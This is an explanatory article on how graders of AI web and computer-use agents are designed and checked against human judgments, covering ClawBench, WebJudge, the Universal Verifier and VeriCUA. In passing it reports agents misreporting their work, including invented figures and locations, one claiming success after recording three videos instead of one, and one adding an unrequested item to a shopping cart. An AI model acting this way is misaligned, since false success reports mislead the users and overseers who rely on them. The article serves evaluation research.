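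Others can run a reproduction test with the same tolerance, but its example agent, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sent only four matching requests. With so few submissions to judge, two grading models could give similar scores on this test without agreeing in general.

A grader that sees only the request also has less evidence. In the DoorDash task, for instance, the request needed a cart identifier, which does not show whether the cart contains a Big Mac. Similarly, if an instruction says "home address", the grader cannot check the address without knowing where the user lives. Some of these details could come from a human run and others from the agent's screenshots.

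Two versions of the second stage show how often this matters. Under the lenient rule, the model accepts a submission if nothing in it contradicts the instruction. Under the strict rule, it rejects anything ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues list these results for the four strongest agents on the 130 tasks, here converted from percentages into numbers of runs:

| Model | Matching request | Pass, lenient | Pass, strict |
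|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71 | 58 | 32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59 | 46 | 24 |
| GLM-5.1 | 63 | 45 | 23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57 | 44 | 16 |

Together, the four agents sent 250 matching requests. The lenient rule accepted 193 of them and the strict rule 95. The verdict on the 98 requests that only the lenient rule accepted, or 39% of the total, therefore depended on which rule the designers chose. Many of these 98 probably don't contain enough information to tell whether the agent did the task correctly.

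The lenient rule became the default on May 20. It might pass a run like the one on Soko Glam, since an empty address field does not directly contradict an instruction to buy a cleanser and a serum. The strict rule would be more likely to catch the missing address but could fail a correct order because the request lists products only by number.

An agent that reaches a phone check or a declined payment may also never send a matching request, in which case it fails at the first stage and cannot pass. Under the new method, at most 111 of the 1,224 original runs (9.1%) could pass, compared with 17.6% under the original grader. The designers plan to regrade the original traces with the new method, but they would first have to deal with tasks such as the Pad Thai order, whose placeholder pattern no request can match.

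The choice of measure also affects the ranking. NAIL Group's *ClawBench Leaderboard*, an earlier page from the benchmark's team, ranked agents by the share of runs that passed both stages. The later leaderboard ranks them by matching requests and uses the full score only to break ties. This would put GLM-5.1 ahead of GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 passed more tasks under both the lenient and the strict rule. The earlier ranking is a better guide for users, who care whether the agent places the right order.

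### Scores since April 2026

The often-quoted top score of 33.3% in the ClawBench paper of April 2026 belongs to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Zhang and colleagues first compared it with six other models: GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. A later version of the paper dropped Kimi K2.5 and added Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the top score stayed the same.

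All these models used OpenClaw, a harness (the software that shows pages to the model and carries out its actions). Zhang and colleagues later tested several models on the same 153 tasks with another harness, Hermes, and again graded them against the human runs. Sonnet 4.6 rose from 33.3% to 56.9%, GPT-5.4 from 6.5% to 25.5%, and Kimi K2.5 from 0.7% to 17.6%. Claude Opus 4.6, which was not in the original comparison, reached 61.4%. The project page lists these results but still gives 33.3% as the "top score to date".

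Changes to the websites between the tests may explain some of the increase, but the harness probably explains much of it. On the second version's tasks, GLM-5.1 sent a matching request in 63 of 130 runs with Hermes and in none with OpenClaw. The lack of any matching requests with OpenClaw suggests a fault in the setup rather than a weak model.

The highest scores on the second version are 44.6% under the lenient rule and 24.6% under the strict one, both for Claude Opus 4.7 with Hermes. These results date from May and June 2026 and do not cover models released since. They cannot be compared directly with the 61.4% on the first version because the tasks, model and grading method differ.

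## Graders that write their own criteria or inspect the computer

Some graders don't need a human reference run. Browserbase, a company that hosts browsers for AI agents, stopped testing agents against fixed step-by-step paths because websites kept changing and agents found other valid routes. In its current grader, a language model works out what the task requires, then looks in the trace for evidence that the agent did it. Some newer graders also inspect the computer that the agent used.

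### WebJudge's three steps

Xue and colleagues built WebJudge to grade runs on Online-Mind2Web. It receives the instruction, the list of the agent's actions and the screenshots, and works in three steps:

1. A language model lists the task's key points, which are the requirements that the instruction states outright. For a restaurant search, they might be the location and a minimum rating. If the instruction contains a word like "cheapest" or "latest", sorting the results becomes a key point.
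2. The model describes each screenshot and scores its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those that score 3 or more.
3. The model reads the instruction, the key points, the selected screenshots and the full list of actions, and answers "success" or "failure".

The second step is a compromise between two older methods. A grader given only the last screenshot can miss a filter that the agent set halfway through. A grader given every screenshot has too much to process, since OpenAI's Operator often produced more than 100 in a run.

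The prompt for the third step sets strict rules for filters. A run fails if the user wants cars from 2004 to 2012 and the agent filters for 2001 to 2012. It also fails if the user wants something under $50 and the agent filters for under $25, because the narrower filter hides valid results. A correct search that finds nothing can pass. These rules suit a benchmark on which most of Operator's errors involved filters or sorting, but they can be too harsh when the user wants a single item, because someone who asked for one car from 2004 to 2012 and got one would probably not care how the agent set the filter.

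WebJudge isn't given the agent's final answer, because some agents don't give one and others include invented claims. Xue and colleagues describe a run in which the agent Browser Use had to find Nissans and Hondas near Kentwood, Michigan, and its answer included cars in Wisconsin and California. In a job search, Browser Use presented a listing as the most recent without sorting the results by date.

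A grader that doesn't see the agent's answer can also miss cases where the agent finds the right information but reports it wrongly or not at all. One person who labelled runs for Rosset and colleagues described an agent that reached the correct page of Brooklyn neighborhood maps but never gave the user the list. WebJudge could pass this run because the screenshots show the right page.

The number of model calls also grows with the length of the run. A run with 47 screenshots takes 49 calls, one for each screenshot and one each for the first and last steps of grading. To reduce the cost, Xue and colleagues trained a small model, WebJudge-7B, to score the screenshots, which leaves two calls to a large model. In their own tests, both versions agreed with people on more than four in five runs.

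### The Universal Verifier

Microsoft Research and Browserbase released the Universal Verifier in April 2026. It checks the agent's final answer against the screenshots. It also writes a rubric with points for each criterion, whereas WebJudge uses a plain list of key points.

In one example from Rosset and colleagues, the user tells the agent to find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and buy it on Amazon. The model writes three criteria from this instruction alone, before it sees the run: identify the face wash, find it on Amazon, and proceed with the purchase only as far as the "critical point", which is the boundary of a transaction, such as a checkout page. An agent that stops there has acted correctly unless the user explicitly allowed it to go further, and "buy it" apparently doesn't count as permission. ClawBench would fail an agent for stopping there, so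 the two graders' pass rates on purchases measure different things.

**Choosing the evidence.** The model scores every screenshot against every criterion. Rosset and colleagues call the resulting table a relevance matrix. In the face-wash run, a screenshot from the middle scored 10 for identifying the product and 0 for the other two criteria. The last screenshot scored 0 for identifying the product, 6 for finding it on Amazon and 10 for the purchase. For each criterion, the verifier keeps the k screenshots with the highest scores, and prefers the later one in a tie. WebJudge gives each screenshot a single score for the whole task. With separate scores, the verifier keeps evidence for each criterion even if it appeared only briefly in a long run.

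The model then records what each selected screenshot shows about its criterion. It determines which conditional criteria apply and checks the rubric's assumptions against what the website contained.

The verifier scores the agent's work against the rubric twice, first using only the text of the agent's actions and later with the screenshots as well. A difference between the two scores can reveal a claim the agent invented. For example, one agent asked to summarise an image-captioning model's performance reported a 6.2% improvement on a standard measure, but the research paper abstract it had opened gave 2.8%. Where the agent's account and the screenshots conflict, the verifier relies on the screenshots.

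The agent also loses points for making claims without evidence and for failing to look at something it needed. For example, it might name the top hockey team in the Western Conference after checking only one of the two divisions. But if none of a business's pages offers online booking, the agent may reasonably report that online booking isn't available.

A rubric cannot list everything an agent should not do, so the model checks the run again for unrequested actions with lasting effects. In one case, a user asked an agent to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor at Amazon and AutoZone, and the agent put the sensor in a shopping cart. An action like this usually makes the outcome a failure but lowers the process score only partially.

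A separate call produces the outcome score. Finally, the verifier labels each error with a code and the step at which it happened. Rosset and colleagues count 24 codes in seven categories, though their published list has 29, including a catch-all "other" code in each category. The codes distinguish, for example, choosing the wrong product from silently replacing one that is sold out. In tests against human labels, the verifier agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Those tests covered the two scores but not the codes or step numbers.

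All this takes many model calls. For a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, Rosset and colleagues count 65:

| Work | Calls |
|---|---|
| Write the rubric, check it for overlapping criteria, score it without screenshots | 3 |
| Score each screenshot for relevance | 47 |
| Extract evidence from the 10 selected screenshots | 10 |
| Settle conditions, check assumptions, rescore, look for side effects, judge the outcome | 5 |

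That total, which excludes the diagnosis, is about a third more calls than WebJudge would need for the same run. The verifier can also repeat the last three calls and take the median process score and the majority verdict, which would bring the total to 71 with three repetitions. The relevance calls can all run at once on a cheaper model, so the waiting time grows less than the number of calls.

### Scoring a rubric with a condition

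The process score, points earned divided by points available, counts only the criteria that apply. In an example from Rosset and colleagues, the user asks for the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi and back on certain dates, or to be told that there are no such flights. The price criterion applies only if the flights exist. In the real run they did, and the agent earned one of that criterion's four points. The last column shows the score for an equally good search if there had been no flights.

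| Criterion | Flights exist | No flights |
|---|---|---|
| Run the specified search | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Find out whether direct flights are available | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Report the price of a window seat | 1 of 4 | does not apply |
| Process score | 10/13 = 0.77 | 9/9 = 1 |

If the verifier had kept the third criterion when there were no flights, the agent's faultless run would have scored 9/13, or 0.69. Rosset and colleagues use a threshold of 0.8 when they need a yes-or-no verdict on process, so this run would have failed.

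This rubric also gives seven points for checking availability and four for the price, which is what the user asked about. If the flights exist, an agent that never mentions a price can still score 0.69. The outcome score should reflect this failure, since the user would not have an answer.

### Faults in rubrics that models write

Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of their verifier's gain in agreement with people to better rubrics. Their early rubrics often contained requirements the user had never stated. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and then find songs by its artists on Spotify. The rubric also gave one point each for ticket information, a link to the event and links to Spotify. The agent missed all three and failed with 5 points out of 9. The same run scored 5 out of 6 and passed under a revised rubric without those requirements.

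Another fault was to penalise one mistake several times. In one task, an agent had to find who has the longest last name in the bands NSYNC and Backstreet Boys, and report that person's net worth. It picked Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. If the rubric has separate criteria for the name and the net worth, a simple grader deducts points under both. The revised verifier checks whether each step was reasonable given the agent's conclusions up to that point, so an agent that correctly looked up Timberlake's net worth loses points only for the name. The process score then shows more accurately what went wrong. The outcome is still a failure because the user gets the wrong answer.

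Early versions of the verifier wrote and scored the rubric in a single call. The model tended to write criteria that the agent had already met, so it now writes the rubric before it is given the run.

Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Graders?*, found related faults in graders for office work at the data company Scale AI. In one task, the same figures earned points in a spreadsheet, a report and a set of slides, so one correct answer counted several times. A model grading a financial memo could not see its charts because the software had extracted only text and tables. The model gave credit for the charts anyway, while noting that it could not verify them. Another model scored three identical copies of a document 0, 0.125 and 0.175.

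Shi and colleagues also tested how AI-written grading scripts handle a single serious error. They had AI models write scripts to check the documents for 38 tasks, then changed the most important number in each document. None of the scripts failed the altered document. Twenty-five still gave full marks, and the other 13 detected the error but lowered the score by at most 10.7%, because it was one item among many. On the web, an order with the right meal and the wrong address could lose equally few points. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend that an error in a core fact should fail the whole task, whatever the other scores. The Universal Verifier's outcome score can serve this purpose if the model doesn't just copy its verdict from the rubric.

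### An AI research agent tries to build the verifier

The Universal Verifier has about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts. The lead researcher, Corby Rosset, developed it over three weeks and 32 experiments. After each change, Rosset and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 140 runs. Agreement on outcome, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from almost 0 to about 0.7.

They then had an AI agent, Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.6, attempt the same work. They deleted all the prompts but kept the code, and gave the agent the general design principles. The agent had to raise kappa without raising the false positive rate, and the software undid any change that broke this rule. A second agent checked that the first was not copying answers from the test runs into the prompts.

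The AI agent's version reached a kappa of about 0.55 in roughly a day. Rosset and colleagues describe this as 70% of the expert's quality in 5% of the time, though 0.55 is closer to 80% of the expert's 0.7. The comparison also overstates the agent's contribution, because the code and the principles already contained many of the expert's discoveries. The agent's own changes were mostly small, such as adjusting a threshold to fix one wrong verdict. The human expert was better at finding the general problem behind several mistakes. After seeing the verifier fail runs over trivial points, such as an unsupported remark that most Coursera courses are free to audit, Rosset added a rule to separate minor faults from critical ones.

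In a second experiment, the AI agent started from the expert's best version and seemed to improve on it. A small gain could be luck, however, because kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 across tests with identical prompts. When the agent repeated a test without changing anything, it found that one of its best results had been lucky. The agent also tuned and tested the verifier on the same 140 runs, which carries the same risk of overfitting as ClawBench's calibration loop.

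The agent's most useful change was to show the rubric score to the model that judges the outcome. If the score is 95% or higher, the model must name a specific critical problem before it can fail the run. This stopped the model from failing some runs over trivial points. But it makes the outcome score depend on the rubric, so a serious error that the rubric doesn't cover becomes easier to overlook.

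### VeriCUA: checking the computer after the run

Screenshots cannot always settle whether an agent succeeded. A document may look correct on screen when the agent has not saved it. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, from Google and the University of Hong Kong, describe a grader that can examine the computer itself once the agent has finished. It works in four stages:

1. It looks around the computer to find the relevant apps, folders and databases.
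2. It writes a list of requirements from the instruction and what it has found, and marks each as mandatory or optional.
3. It looks for evidence on each requirement by viewing the screen, reading files or querying databases, and uses each result to choose the next check.
4. It applies fixed rules to the evidence and returns success, failure or no verdict.

The first stage matters because an instruction to save a note does not specify where the app keeps its notes. A grader that guesses the folder may look in the wrong place and fail a good run. VeriCUA finds the folder first and then searches it, but does not make that folder a requirement. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) uses a similar idea on copies of websites. Its model explores the site before writing a task and gives the grader hints about the expected result, such as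 the name of a new file.

VeriCUA marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. It marks a requirement as met only if there is direct evidence from something that persists, such as a saved file or a database record. It can use the agent's own report of success to decide where to look, but not to show that a requirement is met. It marks a requirement as unmet only if two separate checks both count against it. The run passes if every mandatory requirement is met and fails if any is unmet. Otherwise VeriCUA abstains.

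In one Android task, the agent had to record one video. It recorded three and reported success. The two simpler graders in the comparison passed the run, but VeriCUA found the extra videos in the phone's media storage.

Sun and colleagues compared it with two simpler graders on phone tasks (AndroidWorld), desktop tasks (OSWorld) and tasks in scientific software (ScienceBoard). One simpler grader was a model that saw only the instruction and the last screenshot. The other wrote a checking script for each task without exploring the computer first. All three graders used the same model, and each benchmark's official script supplied the correct verdicts. An abstention counts as a failure in both error rates.

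| | AndroidWorld | OSWorld | ScienceBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR, last screenshot | 15.4% | 27.9% | 24.8% |
| FPR, generated script | 16.9% | 25.9% | 21.7% |
| FPR, VeriCUA | 7.7% | 13.9% | 5.4% |
| FNR, last screenshot | 30.3% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| FNR, generated script | 15.2% | 21.9% | 27.5% |
| FNR, VeriCUA | 12.1% | 28.7% | 40.0% |
| Runs on which VeriCUA gave a verdict | 82% | 78% | 70% |

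Counting abstentions as failures lowers VeriCUA's false positive rate, because a grader that gives no verdict cannot wrongly pass a run. But abstention does not explain the whole improvement. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA also failed fewer successful runs than either of the other graders. On ScienceBoard, it failed as many successful runs as the last-screenshot grader but wrongly passed far fewer runs. On OSWorld, it had a lower false positive rate but more false negatives. The AndroidWorld false positive rate is uncertain because it comes from three wrongly passed runs out of about 40 failures.

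Some of the false positives may be correct verdicts. On OSWorld, VeriCUA passed 28 runs that the official script had failed, and Sun and colleagues conclude the script was wrong about roughly 18 of them. If so, VeriCUA's false positive rate was closer to 5% than 14%. The other graders' rates would probably fall too.

Much of VeriCUA's advantage comes from reading stored data. On AndroidWorld, it reached a verdict on 45% of runs when it could only view the screen, and on 82% when it had access to files and databases, with no additional false positives.

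VeriCUA can also grade from a recording alone, but its advantage over simpler graders on web tasks is then much smaller. On 715 recorded runs from WebArena, it was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 81.3% for the best of three simpler graders. For 23% of the runs, the recording was inconclusive, and VeriCUA used the model's first impression, formed before it searched for evidence. VeriCUA also used at least twice as much text and image data as the three simpler graders combined.

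### Why graders can rarely probe live websites

VeriCUA needs a lot of access. On AndroidWorld, for example, it has full administrator rights over a simulated phone. The software records the apps' stored data before the run and saves a copy of the whole phone afterwards, so the grader can compare the two and repeat any check. Sun and colleagues note that such evidence is available only in environments that researchers can instrument.

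Neither this nor WebArena's scripts can be used on live websites, because the important data is on the company's servers. In the DoorDash order, a grader with administrator rights over the agent's computer could see what the browser had stored, but not whether the restaurant had received an order. On ClawBench, the request blocker would have stopped the order anyway.

Researchers who want to inspect a website's data therefore run the website themselves, as was done for WebArena. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks in business software, resets each application before every task. The agent may use only the browser, while the grader can read database records and files. According to *Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues), the applications that matter most require a login and remember what users have done, so developers train agents on synthetic versions instead. A copy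 is easier to check than the real site, but success on it is weaker evidence that the agent can handle the real site.

On a live site, a grader could at least keep the agent's browser open. The evaluator in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which describes a system for training computer-using agents, examines the workspace before the software shuts it down. A grader with the same access to a DoorDash run could reopen the cart and check the items, address and delivery option. It would see only what DoorDash shows customers, and it would have to avoid changing the order. VeriCUA avoids making changes on a phone or desktop by using a fixed set of read-only commands, but on a website even opening a link can change something.

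## Benchmark designers' own checks of their graders against people

A grader will get some verdicts wrong whatever evidence it uses, so most benchmark designers have people judge some of the same runs and publish how often the grader and the people agree.

The result of such a check depends partly on which runs the designers choose. A random sample has the benchmark's usual mix of successes and failures, while a stratified sample takes a fixed number from each group, such as 30 runs that the grader passed and 30 that it failed. People may judge whole runs or single criteria, such as whether the agent booked the right restaurant. They should judge before seeing the grader's verdict. In the study by Rosset and colleagues, annotators who saw the verdict after labelling changed about a sixth of their outcome labels.

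### WebVoyager's grader and WebJudge

In 2024, He and colleagues reported that their GPT-4V grader agreed with human judgments on 85.3% of a sample of runs. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.70, about the same as the agreement between their human annotators.

A year later, Xue and colleagues tested the same method on Online-Mind2Web and measured only 78.7% agreement with people, even with a newer model, o4-mini, and 73.9% with GPT-4o. They attribute the lower agreement mainly to false claims in the agents' final answers, which this grader reads. The grader also agreed with people less often as the runs of OpenAI's Operator got longer, whereas He and colleagues had tested it only on short runs. The original 85.3% therefore overstated how well the grader would do on later agents.

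WebJudge, Xue and colleagues' own grader, matched people on 85.7% of runs with o4-mini. They had people label all 1,800 runs, 300 from each of six agents, so no sampling was involved. They don't report kappa, but it follows from the figures they do publish. Every disagreement is a run that only one side passed, so

shared passes = (grader's passes + people's passes − disagreements) / 2

For Operator, WebJudge passed 175 runs and people passed 184. They disagreed on 49 runs, so both passed the same 155. The same calculation works for the other agents, including SeeAct, which dates from early 2024, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Computer Use.

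| Agent | People's passes | WebJudge's passes | Shared passes | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 92 | 90 | 69 | 85.3% | 0.65 |
| Agent-E | 84 | 81 | 62 | 86.3% | 0.66 |
| Browser Use | 90 | 78 | 68 | 89.3% | 0.74 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 87 | 72 | 60 | 87.0% | 0.67 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 169 | 142 | 129 | 82.3% | 0.65 |
| Operator | 184 | 175 | 155 | 83.7% | 0.66 |
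| All six | 706 | 638 | 543 | 85.7% | 0.69 |

WebJudge seems to do worse on Claude Computer Use 3.7 than on SeeAct, because its agreement with people is three percentage points lower. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is the same for both. SeeAct failed most of its tasks, which makes it easier for WebJudge and people to agree by chance.

The table also shows that WebJudge is stricter than people. It failed 163 of the 706 runs that people passed, a false negative rate of 23%, and passed 95 of the 1,094 that people failed, a false positive rate of 9%. These errors partly cancel out in an agent's success rate. On average, WebJudge's success rates differ from people's by only 3.8 points, even though it gave a different verdict on 14% of runs.

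WebJudge-7B, the version with a small trained model for choosing screenshots, agreed with people 87.0% of the time. Xue and colleagues trained it on runs from three of the six agents, so the other three are a fairer test. On those, agreement was 86.0%, compared with 84.1% for the ordinary WebJudge, so the improvement doesn't depend on training on runs from the same agents.

### ClawBench's agreement table, worked through

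Zhang and colleagues had people review all 153 runs from each of two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. For each model, they published the percentage of runs the grader passed, the percentage the human reviewers passed and the raw agreement between the two. Each percentage matches only one whole number of runs out of 153, so the number of runs with each combination of grader and human verdicts can be calculated.

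| | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's passes | 51 (33.33%) | 10 (6.54%) |
| People's passes | 53 (34.64%) | 13 (8.50%) |
| Matching verdicts | 143 (93.46%) | 130 (84.97%) |
| Disagreements | 10 | 23 |
| Both passed | 47 | 0 |
| Only the grader passed | 4 | 10 |
| Only people passed | 6 | 13 |
| Both failed | 96 | 130 |
| Kappa | 0.85 | −0.08 |

For Sonnet 4.6, the number of shared passes is (51 + 53 − 10) / 2 = 47. The agreement expected by chance is

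p_e = (51 × 53 + 102 × 100) / 153² = 0.5512

and so

kappa = (0.9346 − 0.5512) / (1 − 0.5512) = 0.85

This is a good result for live websites. The grader wrongly passed 4 of the 100 runs that people failed and wrongly failed 6 of the 53 they passed. The second rate, 11%, is uncertain because it rests on so few runs (95% confidence interval about 5% to 23%).

For GPT-5.4, the number of shared passes is (10 + 13 − 23) / 2 = 0. People failed every run that the grader passed, and the grader failed every run that people passed. The same formulas give

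p_e = (10 × 13 + 143 × 140) / 153² = 0.8608

kappa = (0.8497 − 0.8608) / (1 − 0.8608) = −0.08

A kappa just below zero means that the grader and the people agreed slightly less often than they would by chance. If one set of 10 passes and another of 13 were assigned at random among the 153 runs, there would be a 40% chance that the two sets had no run in common.

The raw agreement of 85% hides this because GPT-5.4 rarely succeeded, and all 130 matching verdicts are failures. A grader that failed every run would have agreed with people on 140 of the 153 runs, or 91.5%. People passed 13 runs and the grader passed 10, so the lowest possible agreement was 130 runs, which is the number Zhang and colleagues report.

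All this assumes the published table is correct, and there is some reason to doubt it. GPT-5.4's median run had four browser actions, and the model quit early on 85 of its 153 tasks. Runs like that are easy to tell apart from a completed order or application. It would be strange for a grader that did so well on Sonnet 4.6 to miss all of GPT-5.4's successes. Someone may have matched the human verdicts to the wrong tasks, for instance, or reviewed a different set of runs. The traces are public, so reviewing the 23 disputed runs again would probably show whether the table is correct.

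Until then, the table is no evidence that the grader can recognise GPT-5.4's successes. The grader's success rate for the model, 6.5%, is close to the human figure of 8.5% only because its 10 wrong passes nearly offset the 13 successes it missed.

The other six models account for about 154 of the benchmark's 215 passes. Zhang and colleagues mention a wider audit that adds two of these models, but the paper's audit section contains no figures from it.

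### Does the grader favour its own model?

ClawBench's grader and its top-ranked agent both run on Sonnet 4.6. A language model may prefer text it wrote itself, so the grader could have inflated that agent's score.

The human pass rate suggests that it didn't. People passed 53 of Sonnet 4.6's runs and the grader passed 51. The grader was also slightly stricter than people on GPT-5.4's runs. Sonnet 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 26.8 points with the grader and 26.1 points with human grading, a difference of one run.

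These two checks cannot show whether the grader was too strict with Qwen 3.5 or GLM-5, the models ranked just below Sonnet 4.6. If it was, Sonnet 4.6's lead over them is too large. The grader may also be better at interpreting its own model's runs. It missed 11% of Sonnet 4.6's successes and, if the table is right, all of GPT-5.4's.

Xue and colleagues argue that this kind of bias is a smaller problem for WebJudge because it mostly judges screenshots of websites rather than model-written text. That argument is weaker for ClawBench, whose grader also reads the agent's messages.

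The most direct test is to grade the same runs with a model from another company. Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *iPrefBench* for a benchmark of phone tasks, where Claude Sonnet 5 was both the grader and one of the seven agents. They report consistent results when Gemini 3.7 Flash graded the runs instead.

### Three checks from 2026

Several newer benchmarks report higher agreement than WebJudge, though none of the three described here uses live websites.

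*CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks for 16 desktop programs, such as the image editor GIMP and the 3D modelling program Blender. Its grader, GPT-5.4, scores each run from 0 to 1, and a run passes at 0.75 or above. Three annotators, who did not know the scores, labelled 960 runs as full successes, partial successes or failures. These included 30 runs that the grader had passed and 30 that it had failed for each program. Only full successes counted as passes when the annotators' labels were compared with the grader's results.

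*SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on professional work such as repairing a bibliography. Each task has a list of narrow criteria, some about the finished work and others about how the agent did it. The grader is GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The human check covers 941 decisions on single criteria, all about the work of one agent, Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 tasks.

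Ning and colleagues' tasks leave out details that the agent must infer from the user's past activity or ask about. "Book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", for example, doesn't give the restaurant's name, the time or the number of guests. The grader checks separately whether the agent made a reservation and whether each detail was right. People labelled 100 sampled runs.

| Check | What people judged | Agreement | Kappa |
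|---|---|---|---|
| Shi, Wang and colleagues | 960 runs | 97.0% | 0.94 |
| Li and colleagues | 941 criteria | about 96% | 0.90–0.91 |
| Ning and colleagues | criteria in 100 runs | 95.7% | 0.89 |
| Ning and colleagues | success in the same 100 runs | 97.0% | 0.94 |

Ning and colleagues' grader misjudged 4.3% of individual criteria but reached the wrong overall verdict on only three runs in 100. Their tasks have about five criteria each, so if the errors were spread evenly, about 20% of runs would contain at least one. But a run fails if it misses any criterion, so once the grader has correctly found one miss, an error on another criterion doesn't change the verdict. The errors may also have been concentrated in a few runs.

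### Why agreement is higher on these tasks

This is partly because narrow criteria leave less to interpret. A criterion like "The reservation is for the intended time" can be checked directly, and Ning and colleagues tell the grader the intended time, which the agent has to find out. On Online-Mind2Web, a grader has to decide what a request for the cheapest option requires, and people may disagree about that too. Rosset and colleagues' annotators, who judged whole web runs, often disagreed with one another.

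The grader can also see more of what the agent did. Shi, Wang and colleagues' agents can type commands as well as use the mouse, and the grader reads the commands' output. If a task asks for a file, the grader treats evidence about the file's contents as more reliable than a screenshot, which may be out of date. On a live shopping site, by contrast, the order is on the company's server.

Some designers use a program to check the result. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that work with pictures and simulated apps. In one task, the agent reads numbers from product images, works out how many of each item to buy, and adapts when the user changes plans. A program then compares the shopping cart with the expected contents. This comparison requires no judgment, although the expected contents must be right. A language model separately judges how the agent worked, and another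 checks whether the simulated user behaved sensibly, since errors by the simulated user could make a good agent fail.

Newer models probably also explain some of the higher agreement. These checks differ in their tasks, agents and graders, so a kappa of 0.94 on desktop tasks doesn't show that the same grader would beat WebJudge on web tasks.

High agreement on criteria also doesn't show that the criteria are any good. If the criteria for a food order omit the delivery address, the grader and the person will agree in passing an order sent to the wrong house. Li and colleagues therefore had two experts rate a sample of their criteria for qualities such as relevance, and the average ratings were about 4.5 out of 5. They also report that about 96% of paired ratings agreed, but they count ratings within one point of each other as agreeing, so high agreement is nearly guaranteed when most ratings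 are fours and fives.

### Why stratified samples need reweighting

Shi, Wang and colleagues took equal numbers of passed and failed runs. This gives enough of each to estimate both kinds of error, but the sample may have a different mix from the full set of runs. They corrected for this by weighting each program's results by the share of runs the grader normally passes.

The correction made almost no difference here. Before it, the grader and the annotators agreed on 930 of 960 runs (96.9%), with a kappa of 0.94. Afterwards, agreement was 97.0% and kappa was still 0.94. The grader normally passes about 53% of runs, so a sample split evenly between passes and failures was already close to the real mix.

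On a harder benchmark the correction could matter a great deal. In the sample, 475 of the 480 passed runs were full successes, and so were 25 of the 480 failed ones. Suppose those two proportions stayed the same but the grader passed only 100 of every 1,000 runs:

| | Full success | Not a full success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: pass | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Grader: fail | 47 | 853 | 900 |
| Total | 146 | 854 | 1,000 |

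Raw agreement would still be 95%, but kappa would drop to 0.78. The grader would miss 47 of 146 successes, or 32%. Quoting the kappa of 0.94 from the evenly split sample would greatly overstate how well the grader works on such a benchmark.

The example also shows why a paper's definition of "false negative rate" matters. Shi, Wang and colleagues use the term for the share of successes among the runs that the grader failed, which was 25 of 480, or 5.2%. The term more usually means the share of successful runs that the grader fails, which for their grader is about 4.5% with the normal mix of runs. The two rates are close with that mix, but in the example above they would be 5.2% and 32%.

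### What an agreement rate leaves out

An agreement rate counts a wrong pass and a wrong failure equally, although they can have very different consequences. Shi, Wang and colleagues use their grader to select runs for training another model. Wrongly failing a run slightly reduces the training data, while wrongly passing one trains the model on a mistake. For them, the most important result is that only five of 480 passed runs fell short of full success, and all five were partial successes.

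Of the 480 runs that this grader failed, annotators called 406 partial successes and 49 outright failures. Agreement in the sample was 97% with partial successes counted as failures, but would have been 55% if they had counted as passes. Counting them as failures makes sense for selecting training data, but a user who wants a rough draft might prefer to count them as passes.

An agent's score can depend heavily on which model grades it. Li and colleagues graded the same 50 tasks again with Claude Sonnet 5.5, measuring how often an agent with written instructions for that type of job met every criterion for the finished work. GPT-5.5 had given Opus 4.8 a score of 52%, close to the 54% from human graders, but Sonnet 5.5 gave it 30%. Both models ranked the three agents in the same order, so a developer could use either one to rank those agents, but should not compare a score from one with a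 score from the other.

Two runs of Li and colleagues' GPT-5.5 grader disagreed on 3.3% of criteria, nearly as often as each disagreed with people. On the strict measure of how Opus 4.8 did the work, one run gave 26% and the other gave 20%, the same as people gave. Small samples add more uncertainty. Ning and colleagues' check found 97 matching verdicts out of 100, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 92% to 99%.

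In at least 48% of the ClawBench runs that passed, the request blocker captured nothing, so the grader had less direct evidence of what the agent tried to submit. Zhang and colleagues do not report agreement separately for these runs, and it could be well below 93%, even for Sonnet 4.6.

A grader can reach the same verdict as a person for the wrong reason. For example, it might fail a run because the agent chose the wrong kind of McNuggets, when the person failed it because the agent never placed the order. This matters little for a leaderboard, but a developer who relied on the grader's explanation would fix the wrong problem.

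Xue and colleagues' annotators and WebJudge judged runs from the same evidence, which did not include the agent's final answer. If an agent opened the right page and then told the user something false, the annotators and WebJudge could both pass the run, and their shared mistake would count as agreement.

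## Comparisons of several graders on the same human-labelled runs

Each grader's designers tested it on a different set of runs, so a fair comparison requires testing several graders on the same human-labelled runs. AgentRewardBench (April 2025) and CUAVerifierBench (April 2026) are two public sets of such runs for web agents.

### AgentRewardBench

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 runs by four agents on 351 tasks. The tasks come from five benchmarks: WebArena, VisualWebArena (similar tasks that involve images), AssistantBench, and WorkArena and WorkArena++, which cover office work in the business software ServiceNow. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL, which were leading models in early 2025 but are now well out of date.

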